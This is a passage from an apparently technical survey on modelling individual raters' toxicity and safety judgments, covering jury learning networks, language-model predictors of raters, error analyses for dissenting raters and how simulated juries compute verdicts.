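On all three datasets, the separate heads did worse than the majority-label model, which gives every rater the same answer. When the researchers pooled all the labels, so that raters with the most labels dominated, the heads did better than the majority-label model on all three datasets and slightly better than AART on irony. Separate heads evidently work for people who have labelled a lot.

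The team added 16 artificial raters to each dataset to find out what the embeddings record. Eight always gave the majority label and eight always gave a different one. After training, the two groups were clearly separated on a map of the embeddings, and real raters were spread out similarly by how often they agreed with the majority. Much of what an embedding records is therefore how often the rater agrees with the majority. The map doesn't show whether the model could predict the contrarians' labels, which is harder than telling the two groups apart.

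### The jury learning network

Gordon and colleagues wanted a model in which the effect of a rater could depend on the text. They based its design on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and gave the model three kinds of input.

The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a BERT-type model trained on English tweets, which the researchers first adapted to toxicity with a separate large dataset. The rater embedding has 32 numbers for each person. The group embeddings, also of 32 numbers, represent traits such as gender, race and political affiliation, and raters who share a trait share its embedding. The model can therefore learn about conservatives, for example, from thousands of people, while the rater embedding records how one conservative differs from the rest.

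The model joins these lists end to end and passes them through a Deep & Cross Network. *Deep & Cross Network* originally referred to a system for predicting clicks on adverts, described in *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017). Gordon and colleagues used its successor, whose central formula appears in *T-JEPA* (2024), a paper on learning from tables of data:

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

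The joined list is $x_0$, and $x_l$ is the result after $l$ cross layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers in $x_l$, using the learned weights $W_l$, and adds the learned constants $b_l$. It then multiplies the result by $x_0$, position by position (the symbol $\odot$), and adds $x_l$.

Multiplication is what the additive design lacks. Suppose one number, $t$, measures how far a comment mocks religion, and another, $r$, measures how much a rater minds such mockery. The first cross layer can produce the product $t \times r$. For a comment about football, $t$ is zero and the rater's sensitivity makes no difference. For a comment that mocks prayer, $t$ is large and the sensitivity raises the predicted score. (In a real network no single number has such a tidy meaning, and a quality like mockery is spread over many of them.)

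Each further layer allows products of one more factor. Gordon and colleagues used three layers, which allow products of up to four factors. One such product might combine the subject of a comment with a rater's religion, age and personal habits of judgment.

The network also has a "deep" part, three ordinary layers that can learn patterns the products miss. Ordinary layers can also learn to approximate products, but they tend to need more parameters. In the advertising study, the network with cross layers made better predictions than an ordinary one with nearly ten times as many parameters. The main comparisons in *Jury Learning* vary the information the model receives about the rater, not how it combines that information, so it is less clear whether cross layers matter as much for toxicity.

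The researchers trained the model in two stages because BERT-type models start to memorise their training data after a few passes, while the rater embeddings, group embeddings and cross layers start from random numbers and need longer. They trained everything together for two passes through the data, then froze BERTweet and trained the rest for another eight. A rater with 20 ratings contributes 200 training examples over all ten passes, compared with 40 over the first two.

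### Why every comment is a cold start

Most requests to a film recommender concern films that many people have already rated. If people with your tastes loved a film, the system can recommend it to you without using any information about its plot. New films lack such ratings, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

A toxicity model faces the cold-start problem with every new comment, because nobody has rated it yet. The model can only compare the comment's wording with that of comments the raters did judge. So Gordon and colleagues trained a language model and a recommender together, instead of letting the recommender learn an embedding for each comment from its ratings, as it would for a film.

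All the predictions for a comment therefore depend on the same encoding of its text. If BERTweet doesn't recognise a new slur, the model will miss it for every rater, including those who would have found it most offensive, and a bigger panel won't correct the error.

### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a moderator wants to know how one rater would judge the comment "Praying won't fix your kid, you idiot". The rater is a mother in her fifties who considers religion important in her life. The scores below are invented, but the steps are those of the jury learning network.

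1. BERTweet reads up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the comment and turns them into 768 numbers, assuming the standard version of the model.
2. The model looks up the rater's own 32 numbers, which reflect the comments she rated in the past.
3. It looks up the embeddings for her groups. The dataset records gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and the importance of religion. If each of the seven has its own embedding, that adds 224 numbers.
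4. The model joins the three parts into a list of 1,024 numbers.
5. The cross layers multiply features of the comment by features of the rater, and the deep layers process the combination further.
6. A final layer reduces everything to one number, say 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 4. That is above the cut-off of 1, so her predicted vote is "toxic".

For another rater, the 768 numbers from BERTweet stay the same and only the other 256 change. The score might be 0.8, a vote of "not toxic". Since the text embedding doesn't depend on the rater, BERTweet has to process each comment only once, and the much smaller network can then produce scores for all 17,280 raters.

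During training, the model's prediction would be compared with her real rating. If she had given the comment a 3, the squared error would be 0.49. Training would then adjust her embedding, her groups' embeddings and the shared layers to bring the prediction closer to 3. This would also slightly change the predictions for everyone who shares a group or a layer with her.

### Language models that read a rater's record

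Newer systems use a large language model and describe the rater in its input. The simplest description is an arbitrary number. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama 3 8B on inputs that began with a line such as "Annotator: unique identifier 72", followed by the text. They used five datasets, including DICES-350, with 2,614 raters in total. The identifier carries no information about the rater until training links it with that person's ratings, so it works much like a rater embedding.

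Another approach is to give a language model examples of the rater's past judgments. This relies on in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. The two best teams in the individual-rater task of Leonardelli and colleagues' 2025 competition used this approach.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models, all since superseded, ten of a rater's past ratings and asked for the rater's label on a new text. This part of their system involved no training. They tried two ways of choosing the ten ratings. One picks texts similar to the new one, while avoiding near-duplicates. The other preserves the rater's usual mix of labels, so a rater who often gives 1s will have many 1s in the prompt.

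The choice made little difference. With GPT-4o, similar texts did slightly better on irony, and the usual mix of labels did slightly better on sarcasm. Similarity of topic may not be a good guide, because two texts on the same subject can differ in what matters to the rater.

The models picked up raters' personal habits. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5, one rater used 0 far more often than the others, even for unrelated questions. The models tended to reproduce this habit, and they never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement over texts that look straightforward. Ignatev and colleagues give a typical case, in which a post reminisced about old coins and the reply was "How old are you?" Most of the raters, but not all, found the reply ironic, while the models predicted that the raters would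 be unanimous.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, which adds two rounds of training. The first trains Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, to make it better at learning from examples. The second uses the competition's own data, arranged so that all the ratings in one input come from the same person. Both rounds train the model only on its errors in predicting the answers, not the texts. The model is thus trained repeatedly to infer a rater's habits from a short record.

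At prediction time, the input contains a description of the task, the rater's demographic details, and as many past ratings as fit into 3,000 tokens, followed by the new text. On average, between 16 and 35 ratings fitted, depending on the dataset. The irony raters had each supplied about 120 ratings, so the input included roughly an eighth of them.

Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of the system one at a time. With only one past rating in the input, the average error rose from 0.78 to 0.93 points on the six-point sarcasm scale and from 1.2 to 2.2 on the question-matching scale. Removing the demographic details hardly changed the errors. Training reduced errors on the larger datasets. On the irony dataset, the untrained model was wrong 33.6% of the time even with the rater's record in its input, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label and 28.9% for the full system.

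The model also assigns a probability to every possible label instead of outputting a single score. For a rater who wavers between 0 and 2, it can put half the probability on each, whereas the jury learning network would output 1. However, the method needs more computing. Predicting the votes of 17,280 raters on one comment, with 3,000 tokens per rater, means processing about 52 million tokens, although storing the processed records for reuse would avoid most of this computation.

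An older design, a BERT-type model trained on pairs of text and rater, clearly beat both of these systems on two small datasets with only four raters, who had each supplied several hundred ratings. The model also used the raters' written explanations. Reading a rater's record seems most useful when there are many raters and little data on each.

### How one rater's ratings inform another's

All of these designs use one rater's ratings to improve predictions for others, except the fully separate models and the system of Ignatev and colleagues, which uses only the past ratings of the person it is predicting. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between giving everyone the same prediction and treating everyone as unrelated. Xu and Jurgens find that most successful models of disagreement work this way.

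Suppose Ana and Beth each rated 20 comments, with none in common. Both gave high scores to personal insults and low scores to swearing. Training moves their embeddings in similar directions because the same adjustment reduces the loss for both. Beth also gave high scores to three comments that mock religion. Ana never saw such a comment, but the model will predict high scores for her too because her embedding is close to Beth's.

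There is little alternative to borrowing information from other raters, because most people in the toxicity data rated 20 comments, which can't cover every subject that a panel might have to judge. Gordon and colleagues point out that without this borrowing, a developer would need a large dataset from every group and every combination of groups.

The risk is that Ana may not share Beth's view of religion. A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for when borrowing goes wrong. It estimates a rater's average score for a type of comment from their own ratings and those of similar raters:

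$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{own average} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{similar raters' average}$$

Here $n$ is the number of relevant comments the person rated, and $k$ sets how much weight the estimate gives to other raters. Neural networks tend to behave like this formula, though they don't calculate it. Suppose a rater gave a score of 3 to each of three comments mocking religion, while similar raters gave such comments 0. With $k = 10$, the estimate is 0.7, which is below the cut-off of 1, so the model predicts "not toxic" even though the rater called all three comments toxic. If the rater had scored 30 such comments the same way, the estimate would be 2.25 and the model would correctly predict "toxic".

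The small size of the embeddings adds to the problem. Thirty-two numbers have to capture all the ways 17,280 people differ, and training uses them for the differences that reduce the total loss most. Learning a pattern that thousands of people share reduces the loss much more than learning one specific to a single person with 20 ratings, which barely changes it. The model may therefore give that person the views of the nearest large group. Gordon and colleagues warn that this can erase unusual individuals and people at the intersection of several groups, and that a developer might wrongly believe their opinions were included. In AART, the penalty on large embeddings has a similar effect because it keeps raters with few labels close to the average.

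Using similar raters' scores can sometimes improve predictions for an unusual rater. A few of that rater's odd scores may be mistakes, in which case similar raters' scores are a better guide to what the person thinks than their own. From 20 ratings, a model can't reliably tell whether an odd score is a mistake or the rater's real opinion.

### Known raters and new raters

An annotator-level model can be tested on how well it predicts the ratings that people in its training data would give to new texts, or on how well it predicts the ratings of people who are not in that data. Good results on the first test are weak evidence of good results on the second.

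Gordon and colleagues tested their model on new comments, with raters who had also appeared in the training data. The 2025 competition did the same, which Leonardelli and colleagues list among its limitations. This is the right test for a panel made up of people from the dataset. A developer who wants to include other people on the panel, such as the users of a particular forum, needs results from a test on raters who were not in the training data.

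Orlikowski and colleagues tested predictions for both known and new raters. When known raters judged new texts, adding their age, gender, race and education to the text improved the predictions a little, and adding the rater's identifier improved them much more. Once the identifier was included, the demographic details added almost nothing. For new raters, neither the identifier nor the demographic details noticeably improved on predictions from the text alone.

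An unfamiliar identifier predictably didn't help, but the failure of the demographic details is more surprising because they had helped with known raters. The researchers found that most of that earlier gain came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

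The text-only model is hard to beat in the second test because the texts the new raters judged could also appear in the training data with other people's labels. In DICES-350, where everyone rated everything, they generally would have. The text-only model could therefore learn in advance what other people thought of each conversation. The experiment doesn't cover new raters judging new texts, where no model would have that help. Still, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues in which rater embeddings also failed to beat the text alone for unseen raters.

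How much a design can do for a new person depends on whether that person has rated anything yet.

| Design | New rater with no ratings | New rater with a few ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One head per rater | Average of the existing heads | Train a new head, from very little data |
| AART | Average rater embedding | Fit a new embedding and keep the rest fixed |
| Jury learning network | Group embeddings | Group embeddings and a newly fitted rater embedding |
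| Language model with an identifier | Demographic details, if the input includes them | Train again with a new identifier |
| Language model with past ratings | Demographic details and general knowledge | Put the ratings in the input, with no training |

In the first column, only demographic information distinguishes one new rater from another, and the results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that it helps very little with prediction. The jury learning network can still predict a new person's score from the group embeddings, but the prediction will be the same for everyone with the same traits.

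The second column is more promising, especially the last row. The system of Ignatev and colleagues offers some evidence, because GPT-4o had no training on the competition's raters and was given only ten examples from each. Its predictions of their sarcasm ratings were off by 0.86 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for always guessing the most common label. On irony the gain was much smaller, with about 30% of labels wrong instead of 31.6%. Part of the gain must also come from GPT-4o's general ability to recognize sarcasm, rather than from the rater's examples. A forum that wants its own members on the panel would at least have to ask each of them to rate ten or more comments first.

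## How accurate the predictions are, and for whom they fail

A panel of predicted votes is only useful if the predictions resemble the votes its members would cast. Researchers check this by hiding some ratings, having a model predict them and comparing the predictions with the actual ratings. The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, measured in points on the rating scale. If a rater gave a comment a 3 and the model predicted 2.4, the error is 0.6.

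### The 2022 test

Gordon and colleagues set aside 5,000 comments from the toxicity data, with 24,545 ratings on the 0-to-4 scale. They compared the jury learning network with two models given less information about the rater.

| Model | What it knew about the rater | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, trained on the same data | Nothing | 0.90 |
| Jury learning network without rater identity | Demographic groups | 0.81 |
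| Full jury learning network | Groups and identity | 0.61 |

Giving the model the rater's groups lowered the error by 0.09, and also telling it which person was rating lowered the error by another 0.20, over two thirds of the total improvement. The researchers didn't test a model given the person but not the groups, so it is unclear whether adding the groups to such a model would have lowered the error further.

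Some groups gained much more than others.

| Raters | MAE, model blind to raters | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The blind model's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters. With jury learning, the difference was about 5%. Later in the study, content moderators composed their own juries, with a far larger share of non-White members than the dataset had. For the people on those juries, the blind model's error was 1.05 and jury learning's was 0.62. This is the paper's best evidence that the method does what its inventors wanted, because developers who change a jury's composition are usually trying to include people whom the blind model predicts badly.

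### What the blind model could not know

The blind model gave one prediction per comment. If one rater gives a comment 0 and another gives it 4, no single prediction can have an average error below 2. Part of the 0.90 error therefore comes from disagreement among the raters, and interpreting the comments better wouldn't remove it.

The size of that part can be estimated. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, give the average standard deviation of the ratings of a single comment in this dataset as 0.73 points, which puts the typical distance between a rating and the comment's average at roughly 0.6. Predicting the average of a comment's actual ratings for every rater would therefore be about as accurate as jury learning, which saw none of those ratings. The rest of the blind model's error comes from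 misjudging that average, which depends on which five people rated the comment.

The test did not include a simpler method, which adjusts a toxicity model's predictions up or down by a fixed amount for each rater. Kumar and colleagues had already found, as Gordon and colleagues mention, that this adjustment made a model far more accurate about individuals. The adjustment captures only how strict a rater is, so without it in the comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.20 comes from learning strictness and how much from learning what each rater objects to. A model that captures only strictness can predict that a panel of strict people will flag more comments, but not that religious members will flag different comments from everyone else.

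The MAE also doesn't measure how many votes are wrong. With the cut-off at 1, a prediction of 2.4 for a rating of 4 is off by 1.6 points but still produces the right vote, "toxic", while a prediction of 0.9 for a rating of 1 is off by only 0.1 and produces the wrong vote. An average error of 0.61 causes the most wrong votes on mild comments, where many predictions fall near the cut-off.

The 0.61 applies to raters who also appeared in the training data. The 24,545 test ratings came from 11,262 people, about two each, and the model had typically trained on 18 or more other ratings from each person.

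### The jury rebuilt on other data

Xu and colleagues provide something close to an independent check of jury learning, which they rebuilt to compare with their own model, DEM-MoE ("demographic-aware mixture of experts"). DEM-MoE contains several small networks, called experts. For each prediction, a gate selects experts, typically two or three, to produce the score based on the text, the rater and the rater's traits. Xu and colleagues assume that people with similar backgrounds often judge in similar ways, so some experts can specialise in particular groups.

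The comparison covered five datasets: DICES-350, the toxicity data, offensive Reddit comments, emails rated for politeness, and conversations between doctors and cancer patients, in which raters imagined themselves as the patient. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity, the task for which Gordon and colleagues had built it. On that task, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic trait used to group the raters.

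One explanation is that many of the toxicity raters were new to the model. Xu and colleagues report that 40% of raters in the toxicity dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other four datasets. They gave every new rater the same default embedding, a list of random numbers that training had never adjusted. Jury learning's cross layers multiply the rater's embedding with the features of the text, so a meaningless embedding can distort the whole prediction.

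The overlap figures are puzzling. Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so a split by conversation should put all of them, not 85%, in both the training and test sets. If researchers split the toxicity comments at random, hardly any test rater would lack training data, because each had rated at least 20 comments. The 40% must reflect an unusual way of splitting or counting. If most of the test raters really were new, the test was much harder than the one in 2022.

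New raters can't fully explain the jury learning network's worse results, though, because DEM-MoE had to predict the same people with the same kind of default embedding. DEM-MoE may have been better prepared by its training, which adds random noise to the rater embeddings and penalises departures from a standard normal distribution, so a random embedding may closely resemble an ordinary rater's. The jury learning network is trained without the noise or the penalty.

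The rebuilt network also differed from the original in several ways.

| | Gordon and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | BERTweet, adapted to toxicity on a second large dataset | ModernBERT |
| Numbers per rater embedding | 32 | 128 |
| Cross layers | 3 | 5 |
| Ratings per training step | 16 | 256 |
| Passes through the data | 10 | Up to 10 |

The first two differences seem the most important. BERTweet's earlier training on tweets and toxic comments gave it a large advantage, and 128 numbers are a lot to learn about a person from some 30 ratings. Xu and colleagues searched for good settings for both models, and tried more for jury learning on toxicity because it was doing badly. They trained DEM-MoE for up to 50 passes, and they acknowledge that they may have missed settings that would have improved the other models. Researchers usually know their own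 model better than the ones they compare it with, and that alone can produce a gap.

In the appendix, Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each text before measuring the error, and DEM-MoE was no longer clearly ahead on toxicity. Many of the rebuilt network's errors about individuals apparently cancel out in the average, which is little help to someone who wants to know how particular people would vote.

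The two tests used different splits, encoders and settings, so the poor result doesn't refute the original one. But it shows that the error of 0.61 depends on more than the design. A developer who builds a jury on a different dataset has to measure the error again.

### Scores on the DICES conversations

DICES-350 is the dataset closest to chatbot safety, and a different kind of model did best on it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from Meta, on the text together with a description of the rater. On a scale where safe is 1, unsure is 2 and unsafe is 3, the model's error was between 0.63 and 0.64, depending on which trait they used to group the raters, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 without fine-tuning.

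These figures are less impressive than they look, because always guessing "safe" would give an average error of about 0.72. That guess would be off by one point on the 6% of ratings that are "unsure" and by two points on the 33% that are "unsafe". The untrained model did worse than this, and the trained model did only modestly better.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the much larger Llama 3.3 70B a demographic description and no training, and its error on DICES was 0.49. The comparison is loose because the test samples may differ, but it suggests that, on these conversations, using a model that is better at interpreting text can reduce error more than training a small model on the raters. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far better at interpreting text.

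Demographic traits helped little on DICES. DEM-MoE's gate sent nearly every group of raters to the same two experts, so it had learned very few differences between the groups. On the doctor–patient conversations, by contrast, a simple method that used only the identities of the rater and the item, and not the text, did better than the fine-tuned Llama. Since the test conversations were new, the method could only have relied on the raters' general habits. How much the rater matters evidently varies a lot between tasks, so results on toxicity don't reliably predict results on chatbot safety.

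### Identity, demographics and new raters

Experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues explain why traits help so little. Their fine-tuned Llama 3 gained much from a known rater's identifier and little from demographic details, and neither helped noticeably with new raters. This pattern held in all five datasets, including DICES-350. On that dataset, they tested known raters by training on 244 conversations and predicting the ratings of 70 others, and tested new raters by training on 86 people and predicting the ratings of another 25. They repeated every setting 30 times with different random starting points, so the small gain from demographics is unlikely to be luck.

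Most of that gain came from raters whom the model could identify by their unique combination of traits. Predictions for raters with common profiles did not consistently improve. In DICES-350, even the most common combinations of age, gender, race and education had only six raters each.

The same effect could account for some of the group gain in the 2022 test. Xu and colleagues count about 2,500 combinations of six traits among the 17,172 raters in their version of the toxicity data. That is an average of about seven raters per combination, and some combinations must belong to a single person. The group-only network in *Jury Learning* used seven traits and predicted raters it had trained on, so it too could have identified some of them from their traits. It is unknown how much of the drop from 0.90 to 0.81 this explains, but comparing raters who have unique profiles with raters who have common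 ones would show it.

The DICES experiment may overstate the gain from using rater identifiers. Orlikowski and colleagues write that they used the 104 raters who remained after quality filtering, but the counts in their appendix include all 123. The 19 extra raters would be those whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, and a rater who always answers "safe" is extremely easy to predict from an identifier. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on these raters, because the other four datasets show the same pattern of results.

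Other studies broadly agree. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how wording and rater traits affect labels, concludes that much of the variation may come from individual reactions to certain items, more than from raters' characteristics or the items alone. But Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details improved the predictions, while identifiers made them less accurate than predictions from the text alone. Nobody has explained the conflict yet, though the datasets and designs differ.

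Orlikowski and colleagues also combined the individual predictions for each text into a distribution and compared it with the real one. The rater identifier helped most on texts that divided the raters. With it, the predicted distributions were nearly as accurate for these texts as for uncontroversial ones on every task except offensiveness. So for known raters, the models learn some of the disagreement that a jury is supposed to represent.

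### How hard it is to beat a constant guess

The 2025 competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues tested individual predictions on four tasks, again with known raters only. The table compares Sorensen and Choi's system, which won overall, with the BERT-type model that did best on the two small datasets and with always guessing the most common label. The figures are the average error as a share of the scale's length for sarcasm and matching questions, and the share of wrong labels for the other two tasks.

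| Task | Raters | Ratings per rater | Constant guess | Sorensen and Choi | BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 23.9% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 31.6% | 28.9% | 31.9% |
| Matching questions | 4 | 500 | 36.2% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | about 480 | 34.5% | 27.0% | 12.4% |

The constant guess finished fifth overall, ahead of five of the nine ranked teams, though some of them had skipped a dataset and received a random guesser's score for it. On irony, only the winner beat it by a statistically significant margin. A panel that relied on such predictions would mostly reflect people's tendency to call a reply "not ironic".

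Results on the two small datasets are much better, but they are weak evidence about juries because toxicity datasets normally don't include hundreds of ratings per person or written explanations.

More ratings per person didn't reliably mean better predictions. The irony raters supplied five times as many ratings as the sarcasm raters, yet the winning system's error was 35% lower than that of a constant guess on sarcasm and only 9% lower on irony. The tasks also differ in many other ways. The irony task covered nine languages, and its raters had only two labels to choose from, so a rater's record contains less information.

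### Raters who disagree with others

All these scores are averages over raters, so they can hide people for whom the model fails. Gordon and colleagues broke their results down by race and gender, but this finds only failures that differ between those groups. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* whether models do worse for people with unusual opinions, whatever their demographics.

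The researchers ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, emotions, politeness and other judgments. The algorithms included models with one output head per rater, several recommender-style methods and some simple averages. For each rater, they calculated two scores from the training data. The disagreement score is the average share of other raters who rated the same text differently. The sparsity score is the share of texts the rater did not rate. They used a regression to estimate how each score relates to the model's error on that rater's hidden ratings, comparing raters only within the same dataset and algorithm.

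| | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Fewer ratings | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

The error is the squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. On a scale from 0 to 4, the square of the range is 16, so an increase of 0.025 corresponds to 0.4 squared points. Suppose a model is typically off by 0.8 points for an average rater, which is a squared error of 0.64. For a rater who dissents one standard deviation more than average, the squared error would be 1.04, so the model would typically be off by about 1.0 point. At two standard deviations, it would typically be off by about 1.2 points. For yes-or-no labels, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrongly predicted votes in every hundred.

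The result is robust in some respects. It held when the researchers resampled the 16 families of datasets 10,000 times, and when they left out each of the six families of algorithms in turn. The second check matters because one of the simple averages uses the mean of other people's ratings as its prediction, so it is bound to do badly on dissenters.

It is also awkward for jury learning, which models raters separately to keep opinions that a majority vote would discard. If the predictions are worst for the people who hold those opinions, a developer can give dissenters half the seats and still predict their votes poorly. The study measures the size of the errors, not their direction. But the partial pooling described earlier pulls raters with unusual opinions toward the views of similar raters, so many of the errors probably make dissenters look more conventional than they are, and the panel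 would then appear to agree with the majority when its real members would have objected.

Lowmanstone and colleagues tested neither jury learning nor DICES, and they deliberately left out demographic information. Their task was also easier in one way, because they hid 5% of the ratings and kept at least one rating of every text in the training data, whereas jury learning is usually applied to comments that nobody has rated. Without any ratings of a comment, a model might predict every rater less accurately, and it is hard to guess how that would change the gap in accuracy between dissenters and other raters.

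On the other hand, Gordon and colleagues found their largest gain for Black raters, whom the blind model had predicted worst. The two findings are compatible because annotator-level models can greatly improve on a blind model for people whose group differs from the majority, and still predict them less well than people who usually agree with everyone. An average error for a group also doesn't show how well the model predicts the group's unusual members. If the error for Black raters is 0.65 on average, it could be 0.5 for most of them and above 1 for a minority. Nobody has published the jury learning network's errors broken down by how much each rater disagreed with others, though anyone with its predictions could calculate them in an afternoon.

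Language models that predict whole groups show a related weakness. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups' answers to questions from 20 surveys and experiments. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them where opinions were spread out. The tested models are several generations old, and larger ones did better, so the scores have probably risen since. But assistant training still pushes a model toward one good answer, which is poorly suited to predicting divided opinions.

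### Does it matter how much a person has rated?

Lowmanstone and colleagues expected larger prediction errors for people who had rated less, but found no support for this. They suggest that people who care about privacy can withhold ratings without making their predictions worse. Their evidence does not establish this, as they partly concede, because they compared people who had rated different amounts and did not test the effect of removing anyone's ratings.

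When Sorensen and Choi cut the input to one past rating per person, the model's errors rose for the same raters. A person is probably harder to predict when the model has fewer of their past ratings, even if people who rate little are no harder to predict overall.

The estimate is also least informative about the people with the fewest ratings. They seldom have any ratings in the test data, because the researchers reserved at least one rating per person for training. The regression gives more weight to people with more test ratings. The estimate therefore offers little reassurance to a developer whose jurors each rated 20 comments.

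Lowmanstone and colleagues also conclude that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is sound advice for many tasks, but it could defeat the purpose of a jury. Detailed guidelines can make raters agree by specifying whose standard to apply, and then the dataset no longer contains the dissent that someone might later want to represent on a panel.

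### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some dissenters are hard to predict because they are inconsistent. A rater who answers carelessly will often disagree with other people, and no model can predict random slips. Carelessness alone would therefore produce a link between disagreement and prediction error, even if models predicted sincere minority opinions perfectly. Without repeat ratings from the same people, the 46 datasets can't separate this explanation from the possibility that models predict sincere minority opinions poorly.

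How often people contradict themselves limits how accurate any model can be. The earlier figure of about 25%, which Xu and Jurgens cite, comes from *Consistency is Key* (2025) by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues. Suppose this applied to a yes-or-no question, and that on each comment a rater gives their less usual answer with probability $p$. Two separate answers conflict if exactly one of them is the unusual one:

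$$2p(1-p) = 0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.15$$

If raters contradict themselves 25% of the time when they rate the same comment twice, even a perfect model of each person would get between 15% and 25% of the votes wrong. The best possible model always predicts the rater's more usual answer. If raters are equally inconsistent on every comment, it would be wrong 15% of the time. At the other extreme, raters might never change their answer on half the comments and choose between the two answers at random on the rest, which also gives 25% contradictions. The model would then be wrong on half of the random answers, or 25% of all votes.

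For ratings on a scale, the lowest possible MAE is at least half the average difference between a person's two ratings of the same item, and at most the full difference. If a quarter of repeat ratings moved by one point, the average difference would be 0.25 and the lowest possible MAE would be between 0.13 and 0.25. Jury learning's MAE of 0.61 is well above that. Toxicity raters may be less consistent than this, but unless they are far less consistent, much of the remaining error comes from the model and the shortage of ratings, and better methods could reduce it.

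A model perhaps shouldn't reproduce some of the answers in the competition data. One of the four tasks used the first-round labels from *VariErr NLI*, whose raters later reviewed their own answers and rejected at least one of them on 188 of the 500 items. The competition scored systems against the original labels, so a system would have lost points for predicting a rater's considered opinion on one of those items.

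Whether a jury should predict considered opinions or first reactions depends on its purpose. A moderator who wants to know how users will react to a comment may prefer first reactions, including any careless mistakes. For a safety decision, considered opinions seem the better target, and a low error on one-off ratings can then be misleading.

Xu and colleagues recommend checking whether raters are consistent before treating their disagreements as meaningful. A developer could show each rater a few comments again some weeks later and compare the model's error with the rater's own inconsistency. This takes little work compared with collecting a whole dataset. If a dissenter gives the same answers both times and the model still predicts them wrongly, the error comes from the model. Random slips by different raters tend to cancel out in the verdict of a twelve-person panel, but if the model shifts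 its predictions for every dissenter toward the majority, adding more dissenters won't correct the error.

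## Filling the seats and computing the verdict

Once an annotator-level model has predicted how every rater would score a comment, computing a panel's verdict takes only sampling and arithmetic. Someone specifies the seats, a program fills them with raters from the dataset, and those raters' predicted scores determine the verdict. Gordon and colleagues used twelve seats by default, the usual size of an American jury, but any number works if the dataset has enough suitable raters.

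### From a list of seats to a verdict

For one comment, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The user fills in a "juror sheet" for each seat, describing who may hold it. The sheet can list one trait (Black), several (a Black LGBTQ+ woman) or a particular rater.
2. The model predicts every rater's score for the comment.
3. For each seat, the program picks a random rater who fits the sheet. Nobody can hold two seats on the same panel.
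4. The program averages the twelve predicted scores.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has 100 panels with the same composition.
6. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. On the toxicity scale, a verdict of 1 or higher means "toxic".

In symbols, if $J_b$ is the set of raters on panel $b$ and $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted score of rater $j$, then

$$m_b = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \in J_b} \hat{y}_j, \qquad V = \operatorname{median}(m_1, \dots, m_{100})$$

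Suppose six seats go to group A, whose predicted scores average 0.7, and six to group B, whose predicted scores average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. The averages of the 100 panels will scatter around 1.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and their median will usually be within a few hundredths of 1.1. The verdict is therefore close to the average of the two groups' mean predicted scores, weighted by their seats. Someone who wanted only the verdict could skip the sampling and add half of 0.7 to half of 1.5.

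Gordon and colleagues chose the median to protect the verdict from a few badly wrong predictions. The idea comes from median of means, a statistical method that Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. The standard version divides the data into separate blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so an extreme value distorts only its own block's average. For $n$ independent observations with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a suitable number of blocks, the error stays below $\sigma\sqrt{32\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

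Jury learning differs from this because the same rater can sit on many of the 100 panels. *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail, 2019) gives the closest analysis, proving a similar guarantee for overlapping blocks drawn at random. Its bound tightens with the number of observations, and adding more blocks can't make up for having too few observations. Drawing 1,000 panels from the same 50 raters would therefore give a developer little more information than drawing 100.

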